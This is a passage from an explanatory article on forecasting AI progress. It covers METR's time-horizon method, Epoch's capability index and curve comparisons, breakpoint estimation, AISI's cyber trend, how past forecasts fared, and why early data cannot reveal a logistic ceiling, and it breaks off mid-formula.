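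The critics are right that the data cannot support phrases like "twice as capable," but that does not make forecasts arbitrary. A forecast for the index, converted correctly, is also a forecast for the horizon, so either both are right or both are wrong. The scale matters when a forecaster extends a straight line, because a line that is straight on one scale is curved on another. Past data can help decide which scale has given better predictions, whatever "true" ability may be. A manager who wants to know whether an AI system can take over a week-long project needs an answer measured in hours of work.

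The argument is also limited because a smooth change of scale can bend a line gradually but cannot put a sharp corner in it. If growth changes abruptly at some date, the change should appear on every smooth scale. Critics reply that the index and the time horizon both join easier tests to harder ones, so if the harder tests separate models more sharply, steady progress may seem to speed up where the two sets of tests meet. Kwa and colleagues did find a jump in success rates between their shortest tasks, which take under a minute, and the rest. Both measures suggest faster growth since 2024, but because they may share this flaw, their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between two independent measurements would be.

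The index also depends on which benchmarks go into it. Ho and colleagues point out that splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would roughly double its weight. A single number also hides differences between developers' models. Anthropic's Claude models did better on a programming benchmark than their estimated capability predicted, and worse on one that requires identifying where photographs were taken.

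A commenter on *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* nevertheless argues that if AI progress is linear, the index is much more likely to show it than the logarithm of the time horizon is, because the index draws on more varied data. However, its points mean nothing to a newcomer. Varied data protect against the quirks of one set of tasks, but they cannot settle the choice between *C* and *H*. *AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem* recommends checking the units before reading a trend, and relying more on concrete milestones and on data about use, economic effects and investment. Such data arrive later and are harder to collect, but their units have meaning outside AI research.

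### How METR estimates a time horizon

METR times skilled professionals on the tasks and takes the geometric mean of the successful attempts' times as each task's length. According to METR, using the arithmetic mean would make the lengths about 25% greater. If a task has no usable human times, a researcher estimates its length.

Each AI system then attempts each task about eight times. METR counts every attempt as a success or a failure. For tasks with a graded result, it sets the passing mark at the level of human performance. It then fits a curve to the results:

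p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^s)

Here *p* is the probability of success, *t* is the task's length, and *h* and *s* are the two numbers to estimate. The formula is a logistic curve in the logarithm of task length, with a ceiling of 100%, and *s* (β in METR's notation) sets how steeply it falls as tasks get longer. METR estimates *h* and *s* separately for each AI system by finding the values that make the observed successes and failures most likely. Many tasks belong to families of similar tasks, so METR gives each task in a large family less weight.

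Solving the equation for *t* gives the horizon at any probability of success:

horizon at probability p = h · (1/p − 1)^(1/s)

50% horizon = h

80% horizon = h · (1/4)^(1/s)

Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of 15 minutes, according to METR results cited in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025). The 80% horizon is almost exactly a quarter of the 50% horizon, so *s* is about 1. The curve then gives the model a 33% chance of completing a two-hour task and an 11% chance of completing an eight-hour task.

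The same formula gives a 99% horizon of 36 seconds, but the data cannot support that figure. METR says that measuring a 99% horizon would require about 300 highly diverse tasks in each band of lengths, with errors in far fewer than 1% of the tasks. The same two numbers determine the whole curve, so even the 80% horizon is not a separate measurement. If an AI system improves only on very long tasks, the best-fitting curve can become shallower and the 80% horizon can fall.

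To estimate the uncertainty, METR repeats the fit many times on randomly redrawn sets of task families, tasks and attempts. For Claude Opus 4.5, it reported a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. Much of this error is common to all AI systems, since a set of unusually hard tasks lowers every horizon. Kwa and colleagues therefore trust the slope of the trend across systems more than any one system's horizon.

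### METR's review of March 2026

In March 2026, METR's Alexander Barry examined how much the published horizons depend on choices in this method. METR had just corrected an error in its software, which had penalized steep curves. Such penalties, called regularization, usually stabilize estimates, but this one made every fitted curve slightly too shallow. For the strongest models, this moved the 50% point toward longer tasks, and removing the penalty cut recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%.

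The logistic curve causes a similar distortion. It predicts almost certain success on very short tasks, but AI systems occasionally fail them. A few such failures count heavily against a steep curve, so the fitted curve is shallower. Barry demonstrated this by changing Claude Opus 4.6's results so that it succeeded on every task under 15 minutes. Although this change only improved the model's results, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, while its 80% horizon almost doubled to more than two hours.

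Barry also tried alternative curves. Some allowed for a small chance of failure on even the easiest task, and others followed the data without a fixed formula. Among the reasonable methods, the estimates for Opus 4.6 varied by a factor of about 1.5 for the 50% horizon and about 2 for the 80% horizon. Barry then tested how well each method predicted results on task families left out of the fit. A logistic curve with the same steepness for all AI systems did best, which suggests that about 230 tasks are too few to estimate a separate steepness for each system.

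A few tasks can also change a model's measured horizon substantially. METR has published 34 of its tasks, and developers could in principle train on them. Without these tasks, the 50% horizon of Opus 4.6 falls from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes, while most other models' horizons change by 5–10%. The drop comes mainly from RE-Bench, a set of five research-engineering tasks on which Opus 4.6 did far better than its predecessor. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks, and Barry suspects that the drop shows how much a few tasks can affect the estimate.

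The human times are the least certain part of the review. Barry estimates that 80% of individual human attempts fall within a factor of about three of a task's true length, and that 80% of researchers' estimates fall within a factor of four. The tasks listed as longest are probably shorter than METR assumes, because the highest values in noisy data tend to be overestimates. This inflates the 50% horizons of the strongest models.

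To estimate how much noise in the task lengths affects the horizons, Barry added more random noise, recorded how the horizons changed, and extrapolated back to zero noise. This extrapolation goes beyond the available data, and Barry cannot rule out any correction between zero and 60%. A cruder check, which capped all task lengths at eight hours, lowered recent models' 50% horizons by 10–15%.

| Claude Opus 4.6, logistic curve | 50% horizon |
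|---|---|
| All tasks | 11 h 59 min |
| All tasks, corrected for noise | 7 h 38 min |
| Private tasks only | 7 h 11 min |
| Private tasks only, corrected for noise | 5 h 20 min |

The highest figure is 2.2 times the lowest. That is a little more than one doubling, or about five months of progress at METR's rate of one doubling every 131 days. If METR had overestimated every model's horizon by that factor, each milestone would arrive about five months later. But the noise correction hardly changes 50% horizons for models before Opus 4.5, so applying it would also make recent growth look slower.

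Most of these alternatives stay within METR's published confidence intervals, which are very wide. Barry judges that the choice of tasks matters more than any choice of statistical method, and it alone often makes a horizon uncertain by a factor of two in either direction. At the time of the review, no task was longer than 30 hours.

### The flat stretch from 2 to 30 minutes

METR's formula also assumes that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, tested this assumption on METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. They replaced the straight line with a spline, a flexible curve made of smoothly joined pieces:

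log-odds of success = a − b · f(log₂ t)

The log-odds are the logarithm of the ratio of the chance of success to the chance of failure. The number *a* is the ability of an AI system, *b* is a steepness shared by all systems, and *f* is the spline, which converts human time into difficulty for AI. If *f* is a straight line, the formula reduces to METR's curve with a common steepness. Barry had already tried fitting a separate spline to each system, but these did not beat the common-steepness curve. A shared spline can use the results of all 26 systems to estimate one shape.

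The fitted spline is close to a straight line over most of its range but nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes. Tasks that take a person 30 minutes are, on average, only slightly harder for an AI system than tasks that take 2 minutes. Moving from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one therefore required much less improvement than moving from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases and look equally large on a logarithmic chart.

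The claim that every doubling represents the same amount of progress therefore fails in this range. If ability rose at a constant rate, the horizon's growth would seem to speed up across the flat stretch and slow down afterward. A forecaster who fitted a trend to that period could mistake a property of the tasks for a change in the pace of AI progress. The most affected systems are from the era of GPT-4, which had a horizon of about 4 minutes. For the strongest systems, the old and new success curves nearly coincide.

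Nguyen and Fithian also fitted a fuller model, in which each task has its own difficulty, scattered around the spline. This model accounts for repeated attempts at a task not being independent. In 83% of cases, an AI system passed every attempt at a task or failed every attempt, compared with about 60% if the attempts had been independent. On all 12 measures, both new models predicted results on left-out task families better than the common-steepness curve did.

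Much of that advantage comes from six systems with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, and for most individual systems the difference could be due to chance. The analysis also assumes the human times are accurate, although 29% of them are expert estimates. Errors in task lengths tend to flatten the relationship between length and difficulty, so they may account for part of the flat stretch.

Nguyen and Fithian then compared METR's published horizons with the abilities (*a*) from their fuller model. After rescaling, the abilities match the logarithms of METR's horizons almost perfectly (R² = 0.996), a visibly closer match than with the horizons recalculated from the spline. METR's chart may therefore work more like an ability index with its axis labeled in minutes, which would make it more similar to Epoch's index than the two charts suggest. Nguyen and Fithian argue that if the true relationship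 between time and difficulty is not a straight line, the published numbers should not be called time horizons, though they may still be good measures of ability.

Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute the exponential rise. They treat the growth over time as an empirical finding, and release dates play no part in estimating the horizons. Their concern is that difficulty might not keep rising evenly with task length beyond 30 hours. The data they used end with Claude Mythos in May 2026, before METR added much longer tasks. If difficulty barely rises with length among week-long tasks, a small gain in ability would raise the horizon sharply. If it rises steeply, the horizon would grow slowly even while ability kept improving.

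## Testing candidate curves against past data

After choosing a unit, a forecaster still has to choose a curve, and every method of comparing the candidates can miss something.

### How well a curve fits

The simplest test measures how closely a curve follows the data used to fit it. The usual measure is R², the share of the variation in the data that the curve reproduces. A high R² is weak evidence for the curve's shape, as with the Llama and Qwen models. For example, if the measurements for years 0 to 5 are the square numbers 0, 1, 4, 9, 16 and 25, the best straight line through them has an R² of 0.92, although the series clearly bends upward. For year 10, the line gives 47, but the true value is 100.

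The pattern of the errors is more informative here than their size. The points lie above the line at both ends and below it in the middle, so a plot of the errors by date shows the bend.

#### Raw errors and logarithmic errors

Least squares, the standard way of fitting a curve, minimizes the sum of squared errors. When a series grows exponentially, the best-fitting curve depends on whether the errors are measured in raw values or in logarithms. The next table compares two invented curves with four of METR's time horizons, using the round numbers given in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026).

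| AI model | Measured horizon (minutes) | Curve A | Curve B |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 4 | 40 | 4 |
| o1 | 40 | 80 | 40 |
| GPT-5 | 180 | 180 | 180 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 720 | 720 | 648 |
| Sum of squared errors, in minutes | | 2,896 | 5,184 |
| Sum of squared errors, in base-10 logarithms | | 1.09 | 0.002 |

Curve A puts GPT-4's horizon at 40 minutes instead of 4, an error of 36 minutes. Curve B is only 10% too low for Opus 4.6, but that is an error of 72 minutes, so curve A has the smaller raw error. Squared error on raw values therefore depends mostly on the latest points. On a log scale, an error of a factor of two counts equally at 4 minutes and at 720, and curve B fits much better.

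A curve's errors in predicting the time horizon are better measured on logarithms, because the horizon's measurement errors are roughly proportional to its size. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives the original GPT-4 a horizon of 3.5 minutes, with a 95% interval of 1.6 to 6.9, and Claude Opus 4.5 a horizon of 320 minutes, with an interval of 170 to 729. Both intervals run from about half the estimate to about double it, although the first is about five minutes wide and the second more than nine hours. Raw errors make more sense when the harm from a mistake depends on its absolute size, as it does for a grid operator who ends up short of power. An R² on raw values and an R² on logarithms measure different things, so comparing them cannot show which curve is better.

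### Penalties, left-out points and backtests

Adding a parameter to a curve never makes its best fit worse, even if the parameter only follows noise. The *Bayesian information criterion* (BIC) adds a penalty for each parameter. For least squares it is, up to a constant,

BIC = n · ln(S/n) + k · ln n

where *n* is the number of data points, *S* is the sum of squared errors and *k* is the number of parameters. The curve with the lowest BIC wins. With 12 data points, an extra parameter has to cut the squared error by at least 19% to pay for itself. With 100 points, 4.5% is enough.

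The BIC formula treats errors as independent, but AI models tested on the same tasks share some of their errors. It also doesn't account for what a curve does beyond the data. For example, an exponential with an adjustable baseline and a hyperbola can both have three parameters. If they do, BIC compares them only on past errors, even though the hyperbola reaches infinity at a finite date.

*Leave-one-out prediction* removes one data point, refits the curve to the rest, and measures how far the new curve is from the removed point. Repeating this for every point reveals curves that bend to follow individual measurements. However, nearly every removed point has neighbors on both sides, so the test mostly measures how well a curve fills gaps in past data. The exponential and logistic curves for the largest data center would both do well on this test, even though their forecasts for 2031 differ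 77-fold.

A *backtest* comes closer to real forecasting because the forecaster fits each curve to early data only and scores its predictions of later data. In a backtest with a growing window, the forecaster then adds the next data point to the early data and repeats the test. The resulting scores overlap because many of the same later AI models appear in successive tests. A three-year record also cannot test five-year forecasts, and the person choosing the candidate curves usually already knows how the series turned out.

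METR chose an exponential trend mainly because it fitted the data well. For 12 frontier models from 2019 to 2025, Kwa and colleagues found that a straight line through the logarithms of the horizons had an R² of at least 0.96, while linear and hyperbolic curves fitted poorly. They did not adopt a double exponential, in which the growth rate itself grows exponentially. It would fit at least about as well, because it includes something very close to the plain exponential as a special case, but they thought its extra parameters were more likely to overfit 12 points than to improve the forecast. They set the logistic curve aside because nothing in the data indicated a ceiling, a decision that critics have disputed.

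### Epoch AI's comparison of eight curves

In April 2026, Epoch AI published a more thorough test, designed to find out whether AI progress had accelerated. It used four measures:

- the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), extended back to March 2022 with a score for GPT-3.5
- the natural logarithm of METR's 50% time horizon
- a mathematics index, which Epoch built from several sets of competition and research problems
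- an index built from WeirdML V2, a benchmark of unusual machine-learning tasks

Epoch estimated ability and question difficulty together for both new indexes, much as it does for the ECI. It then fitted eight curves to each measure, where *t* is the number of years since the first observation.

| Curve | Formula | Parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Global linear | y = a + bt | 2 |
| Reasoning split | One line for reasoning models, another for the rest | 4 |
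| Piecewise linear | One line, or two that meet at a breakpoint | 2 or 4 |
| Log-augmented linear | y = a + t(b + c · ln t) | 3 |
| Quadratic | y = a + bt + ct² | 3 |
| Power law | y = a + b(t + t₀)^p, with p > 1 | 4 |
| Exponential | y = a + b · e^(ct) | 3 |
| Hyperbolic | y = a + b/(t₀ − t) | 3 |

For the time horizon, *y* is already a logarithm, so the global linear curve is METR's usual exponential trend, and the curve called exponential is a double exponential in minutes. The piecewise model includes a breakpoint only if the improvement in fit justifies it under BIC.

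#### The test

Epoch used a backtest with a growing window. The first window ended in January 2024 for the time horizon, June 2024 for the ECI, September 2024 for mathematics and January 2025 for WeirdML. These dates left at least four or five data points for each curve. Epoch scored the predictions by their root mean square error (the square root of the average squared error) for the next data point and for all points within 3, 6, 9 and 12 months. It chose six months as the main forecast distance because the data covered too little time for much longer forecasts.

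The definition of a data point can also affect the result. If a chart shows the best score available on each day, frequent releases can make progress look faster. Epoch therefore repeated the analysis with four versions of each dataset. One contained only models that set a record on release, and another contained the main numbered releases of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The other two had a value for every day. In one, the value stayed flat between records, and in the other it rose steadily from one record to the next. All four versions led to the same broad conclusions.

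Epoch then tested how easily the winner could change by dropping one observation at a time, or a continuous tenth of the daily values, and ranking the curves again. Any curve that beat the original winner in at least 5% of these trials joined the set of best-performing curves. Epoch describes this as an approximate technique, not a formal statistical test.

#### The results

Epoch found strong evidence of acceleration in the ECI, the time horizon and the mathematics index. Across these measures, the reasoning split did best. Reasoning models started at a higher level and improved two to three times as fast as other models. But several other accelerating curves also did well on each measure, so Epoch could not determine a precise growth rate.

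A single straight line fitted the WeirdML data best, showing no acceleration. Models get only five attempts to submit working code on this benchmark and cannot use outside tools. Epoch suggests that recent training has not focused on such conditions. WeirdML also had only about a year of data from before reasoning models, which makes a change in the trend hard to detect.

*WeirdML Time Horizons*, by the benchmark's creator, converts WeirdML scores into time horizons and finds a doubling about every five months, from 24 minutes for GPT-4 to 38 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. Its figures imply a doubling time of 5.3 months from June 2023 to June 2024 and 4.6 months from then until February 2026. That change is small given the wide error bars, so the trend is fast but roughly steady.

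The three accelerating measures mostly cover programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers and developers have concentrated their training. Epoch warns that progress in other abilities may not have sped up as much. It also notes that "reasoning" refers to several changes that came within a few months of one another, including using more computation to answer and more reinforcement learning, a training method that rewards successful attempts.

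The winning model also benefits from hindsight. A forecaster in June 2024, when the ECI backtest begins, could not have drawn a separate line for reasoning models, because the first one came out that September. The backtest can show that the split describes the period well, but not that anyone would have predicted the change. The early windows also put flexible curves at a disadvantage, because a power law with four parameters can fit four or five points almost exactly and then give a forecast that is far off.

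#### A check against a later model

The reasoning split describes a one-time acceleration. Since the leading models now all reason, its forecast is a straight line, whereas a quadratic keeps accelerating. The two can be roughly compared using the scores in Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, which end in December 2025. The table shows three curves drawn exactly through the scores of record-setting models up to Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025, and the score each curve would have predicted for September 2026.

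| Curve | Models on the curve | Forecast ECI |
|---|---|---|
| One line for all models | GPT-4, Gemini 3 Pro | 162.3 |
| Line for reasoning models | o1-preview, Gemini 3 Pro | 166.5 |
| Quadratic | GPT-4, o1-preview, Gemini 3 Pro | 172.1 |

The best score that September was 166, almost exactly on the reasoning line. This is only one test, and the curves were drawn through just two or three points. Later benchmarks can also slightly change earlier scores. Still, the three forecasts were ten points apart after less than ten months, and the data contradict both the slowest and the fastest.

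### Choosing the window

A forecaster who has chosen an exponential still has to decide how far back the data should go. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* gives a doubling time for each of three starting years. The last column of the table shows when the 50% horizon would reach a working month of 167 hours at each doubling time, starting from Claude Opus 4.6's horizon of about 12 hours in February 2026.

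| Data since | Doubling time | Growth per year | One-month horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days | 3.6-fold | February 2028 |
| 2023 | 131 days | 6.9-fold | June 2027 |
| 2024 | 89 days | 17-fold | January 2027 |

The dates differ by 13 months, and the gap grows for more distant milestones. Over three years, the horizon grows about 48-fold at the slowest rate and about 5,000-fold at the fastest.

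The growth rate matters far more to such forecasts than the exact level of today's horizon. Kwa and colleagues illustrate this with OpenAI's o1, which had a horizon of 39 minutes. If horizons kept growing at their past rate, a one-month horizon would follow 4.8 years after o1. That date would be 0.6 years later if o1's true horizon were half as long, and 4.8 years later if the doubling time were twice as long.

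A long window averages out noise but mixes periods that may have had different growth rates. A short window adapts to a change in growth rate, but it contains few models, so the fit depends heavily on the latest ones, which are also the hardest to measure. Lee points out that METR's interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours because the model solved some of the hardest tasks in the set, and concludes that the apparent acceleration of early 2026 could be a statistical artifact.

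In early 2025, Kwa and colleagues found that models' time horizons had doubled every 207 days since 2019, and every 143 days among models released in 2024. An exploratory analysis of 2024 models on the longer tasks gave a doubling time of about three months, but they thought the data too thin for a robust extrapolation. If Claude 3.7 Sonnet's one-hour horizon in February 2025 is extended at these rates, the forecasts for Opus 4.6's release a year later are 3.2, 5.4 and 14 hours respectively. METR measured 12 hours. The three-month doubling time gave the closest forecast, while the forecast from the 207-day doubling time fell outside even METR's wide interval.

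The short window did better because the pace had changed in 2024, so the result doesn't show that short windows are better in general. If the pace had stayed the same and a few strong models had come out by chance, the long window would have predicted better. A forecaster rarely knows which is happening until more models come out.

The estimated doubling time depends on the choice of tasks as well as the window. On METR's older task set, it was 165 days since 2023 and 109 days since 2024. Expanding the set from 170 to 228 tasks shortened both estimates by about a fifth. The change lowered the horizons of two early versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised GPT-5's by 55%, which made the line between them steeper. METR suspects that the new tasks differ slightly in difficulty from the old ones. It had timed people on only five of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more.

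The estimate since 2019 combines results from the old and new tasks, because METR did not retest GPT-2, GPT-3 or GPT-3.5 on the new ones. METR's 95% interval for the doubling time since 2023 is 107 to 161 days. The 89 days measured since 2024 falls outside it because the interval does not account for the choice of start date. Poleg, a writer who charts METR's later results, gives 188 days for the whole period and 129 since 2023, so those two estimates have barely changed.

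### Finding a breakpoint

A *breakpoint* is a date at which the trend changes. Estimating one from the data avoids choosing a window by hand, but a breakpoint is hard to locate when the series contains few models. Epoch AI finds that growth in the ECI accelerated by 90% in April 2024 and growth in METR's horizon by 40% in October 2024, and says both changes roughly coincide with the rise of reasoning models.

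The April date is five months before the first reasoning model, possibly because the score jumped when that model arrived. Suppose an index rises 6 points a year, jumps 3 points when reasoning models arrive, and then rises 14 points a year. The steeper line, extended backward, meets the earlier one 3/(14 − 6) years before the jump, or 4.5 months. A fit that requires the two lines to meet will therefore tend to date the change too early. A jump of that size is plausible, since o1-preview beat the previous record by 2.9 points.

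Moving a breakpoint by one model can more than double the estimated acceleration. Anthropic tested Claude Mythos Preview on an internal version of the ECI, which Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) distinguishes from the public one. According to *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, growth rose from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year, a factor of 1.86, if the break is placed at Claude Opus 4.5. Placing it at the next model, Opus 4.6, gives a rise from 15.7 to 67.4 points a year, a factor of 4.28. With the later break, the slope of the second line depends almost entirely on the difference in score between Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview, which came out only two months later.

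Mythos Preview was 5.8 points above the earlier trend line, but the next Claude model, Opus 4.7, was only 1.0 point above it, according to Anthropic figures that a commenter quotes under *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*. Opus 4.7 did not affect the estimated acceleration because Anthropic's trend uses only record-setting models. Such a trend includes every unusually strong model and leaves out the more ordinary ones that follow, so it can make a temporary jump look like a lasting change of pace.

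Data from later models have made a lasting change in the rate of progress more likely. METR's estimate that Anthropic's progress has been 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 includes unreleased models. Without the newest of these, the figure was 1.7, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi acknowledges that the public models alone are compatible with a single jump at Mythos and no change in the rate afterward, but argues that the internal models rule this out. METR also warns that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, in which case part of the acceleration would be a return to a normal rate.

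### The UK institute's cyber trend

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, measures their 80% time horizon on tasks that require finding and exploiting security weaknesses. In November 2025 it estimated that this horizon was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026 it had revised the estimate to 4.7 months, based on progress since reasoning models arrived in late 2024. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* then reported that Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had far exceeded both trends. AISI could not tell whether these results were an isolated break or the start of a faster trend.

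AISI also tested whether the February estimate depended on any single model. Leaving out one model at a time gave doubling times between 4.1 and 5.0 months, so no single model changed the estimate much. But this check doesn't show whether future models will continue the trend. The earlier estimate of 8 months was well outside that range, and the next two models were above the trend.

The measurement was also nearing the top of its range. Only six tasks take experts eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt. AISI limits each attempt to 2.5 million tokens, the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes. Without this limit, models succeed too often for AISI to calculate a horizon. The limit keeps models comparable over time, but it understates what models, especially the newest ones, can do with more tokens.

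Other data partly support the faster rate. AISI calculated a doubling time of 4.2 months from METR's 80% horizons since late 2024, or 4 months with Mythos Preview included. Lyptus Research applied METR's method to offensive cyber tasks with ten security professionals. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports that Lyptus found doubling times of 9.8 months since 2019 and 5.7 months since 2024. The three series cover related skills, so they are not three independent confirmations. In both cyber series, the estimate depends heavily on the period used.

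### Forecasts scored by later events

Forecasts published in advance avoid the hindsight that can affect a backtest. The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters, people with strong records in earlier forecasting competitions. Between April 20 and May 11, 2026, it asked them to predict the longest 80% time horizon METR would report by the end of the year. The record at the start of the survey was 1.5 hours. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* gives median forecasts of 3.4 hours for experts, 3.5 for superforecasters and 3 for the public.

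On May 8, before the survey closed, METR added Mythos Preview with an 80% time horizon of 3 hours 6 minutes. By then, the record had already passed the public's median forecast for December and was close to the other two medians.

A simple extrapolation would have given more than 3.4 hours. A record of 1.5 hours in April would have to double every 216 days to reach 3.4 hours by the end of December, slower than METR's trend in any of its three windows. Doubling every 196 days would give 3.7 hours, and doubling every 131 days would give 5.8. These rates are for the 50% horizon, but Kwa and colleagues found almost the same doubling time for the 80% horizon.

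The panel's longer forecasts were even more cautious. The median expert expected an 80% horizon of eight hours by 2030, the median superforecaster by 2028 and the median member of the public by 2037. Eight hours is 1.4 doublings above Mythos Preview's level, which would take about nine months at METR's slowest rate. The experts' date therefore makes sense only if they expected a sharp slowdown or doubted that the recent pace was real.

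Forecasters made a similar error in an earlier tournament. From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 169 experts and superforecasters about long-term risks to humanity, along with shorter-term questions. By mid-2025, 38 of the shorter-term questions had answers, and the institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that the two groups had been about equally accurate overall. But its *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reported that both groups had underestimated AI progress, superforecasters more so. Language models scored much higher than either group had expected on tests of mathematics, general knowledge and reading comprehension.

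One possible cause is what psychologists call *exponential growth bias*. People who continue an exponential series by intuition tend to end up far too low. For example, someone who sees 1, 5 and 25 and keeps adding the last increase of 20 expects 65 two steps later, but the true value is 625. Calculating the extrapolation explicitly removes this error.

Low forecasts can also come from people who understand the arithmetic but expect the trend to end. In a survey about progress during 2025, the median forecast was close on four benchmarks and 20 percentage points too low on Cybench, a set of cybersecurity problems. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* examined some respondents' reasons and found that some had relied on how hard the benchmark seemed instead of extending the existing trend. Better arithmetic would not correct that judgment, and a forecaster who expects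 a slowdown needs evidence for it, such as a limit on computing power.

Some forecasts have been too high. In December 2024, a writer for the blog Planned Obsolescence made predictions for the end of 2025, and later found them somewhat too high on benchmark scores and much too low on AI companies' revenue. Extrapolations of METR's chart were also too high for OpenAI's internal research tasks, on which Naam finds that the 80% horizon grew much more slowly between June and October 2026.

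## Whether and when growth levels off

None of the eight curves that Epoch AI compared has a ceiling, and METR set the logistic curve aside because its data showed no sign of a ceiling. But exponential growth always ends, because money, energy, customers or something else it depends on runs out. The early part of a growth curve contains almost no information about when that will happen.

### Why early data do not reveal the ceiling

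A logistic curve describes growth that slows as a quantity approaches its ceiling:

dy/dt = k · y · (1 − y/L)

Here *y* is the quantity, *L* is the ceiling, and *k* is the growth rate far below the ceiling. The factor in parentheses is the share of the ceiling that is still unused. The solution is

y = L / (1 + e^(−k(t − t₀)))

where t₀ is the date of the inflection point, at which *y* is half of *L*. Now let E = L · e^(k(t − t₀)), an ordinary exponential with growth rate *k*. Substituting it into the solution gives

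y = E / (1 + E/L)

When *E* is much smaller than *L*, the denominator is almost 1, so *y* almost equals *E*. The gap between them, as a fraction of *E*, is exactly y/L. At 1% of its ceiling, the logistic curve is 1% below the exponential, and at the inflection point it is 50% below.

The next table compares an exponential that doubles every year with two logistic curves whose ceilings differ tenfold.

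| Year | Exponential | Logistic, ceiling 1,000 | Logistic, ceiling 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 8 | 7.94 | 7.99 |
| 5 | 32 | 31.0 | 31.9 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 506 | 929 |
| 15 | 32,768 | 970 | 7,662 |

In year 5, the two logistic curves differ by less than 3%. Suppose the true ceiling is 10,000 and a forecaster knows the exponential exactly. If the year 5 measurement were 3% too low, the forecaster would estimate a ceiling of about 930. If it were 3% too high, it would lie above the exponential, and no ceiling could fit it. METR gives this kind of sensitivity as a reason for not fitting a logistic curve to its time horizons, whose errors are far larger than 3%. This sensitivity is a good reason to distrust a fitted ceiling, but it does not show that there is no ceiling.

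The date of the inflection point is less sensitive to the height of the ceiling. A ceiling ten times as high takes only 3.3 more doublings to reach, because 2 to the power 3.3 is about 10. If the time horizon doubles every 131 days, a tenfold error in the ceiling moves the inflection point by about 14 months.

On a logarithmic scale, a logistic curve flattens from the start, because its proportional growth rate is k(1 − y/L), where y is the quantity, L is its ceiling and k is the growth rate when y is near zero. The rate has fallen by a tenth when the quantity reaches a tenth of its ceiling, and by half at the inflection point. A forecaster who suspects a ceiling can therefore check whether the doubling time is lengthening.

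#### Other S-shaped curves

All of this assumes that the curve is exactly logistic. Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues (2021), in *Sigmoids behaving badly*, show that other S-shaped curves can be even harder to predict. In one of their examples, the quantity grows as a pure exponential until it reaches half its ceiling, then begins to slow. Until that point, even unlimited perfect measurements could not distinguish a low ceiling from a high one.

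Something similar can happen when a new technology spreads. If the first users behave differently from everyone else, data about them can't be used to predict how many others will follow.

Sandberg and colleagues also note that curves fitted before the true inflection point typically err by placing it close to the present and the ceiling near twice the current level. They suggest treating such a ceiling as a lower bound, unless there is reason to think that growth will slow abruptly.

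They recommend using outside knowledge about the process, but their demonstration of its value is weak. They simulated five noisy measurements from the early part of a logistic curve with a ceiling of 1, and repeated this 500 times. The average estimate of the ceiling was 0.88 without the true growth rate and 1.04 with it. However, they had assumed in advance that every ceiling between 0 and 2 was equally likely. The average of that range is 1, so a method that ignored the data would have estimated the ceiling exactly.

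### What epidemic forecasters found

Epidemic forecasters also have to predict when growth will level off, but they have the advantage of knowing that an epidemic cannot infect more people than there are. Their forecasts can still be far too low. Sandberg and colleagues cite a peer-reviewed forecast from July 2020 of 14.12 million COVID-19 infections worldwide, and the count was at least ten times as high by the time they wrote.

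In *Predictability*, Castro, Ares and colleagues (2020) fitted a model of an epidemic under lockdown to Spain's COVID-19 cases up to March 29, 2020. The model matched the past well, but its 95% range for the future included both a flattening curve and continued exponential growth. It gave a 26% chance that the lockdown would produce a peak at all. The peak came around April 18. This doesn't show that the 26% was wrong, partly because Spain tightened its lockdown on March 30, the day after the fitted data ended.

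Better data would not have solved the problem. When Castro and colleagues repeated the exercise with error-free simulated data, the possible paths still spread apart quickly. They also found that a slowdown alone is not evidence of a coming peak. In their model, a lockdown that is too weak also slows the growth in cases, but the growth then continues exponentially at a lower rate. Similarly, slower growth in computing power could lengthen the doubling time for AI without creating a ceiling.

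Turning points are much easier to recognize once they have passed. *Real-time Forecast of Multiphase Outbreak* identifies three turning points in Toronto's 2003 SARS outbreak, each detectable in the data only 5 to 10 days after it happened. For the turning point on May 24, a fit to data up to May 25 put the maximum number of cases at 223, with a range of 200 to 247, and by June 6 the estimate had settled at 249. *Simple framework for real-time forecast in a data-limited situation* likewise reports that estimates of the final size of Brazil's Zika outbreak converged only when the data extended slightly past the turning point.

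### The case that AI progress is leveling off

In *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (February 2026), Ge, Bastani and Bastani challenged METR's exponential trend. They fitted a logistic curve to the 50% time horizons of 15 frontier models, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. The curve's inflection point fell on June 6, 2025, so on this fit growth had already begun to level off.

They also proposed an explanation. Language models first improved because developers used more data and built larger models. As those gains ran out, training in step-by-step reasoning started a new wave of progress. Their second model multiplies the two:

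horizon = γ₁ · base · (1 + γ₂ · reasoning)

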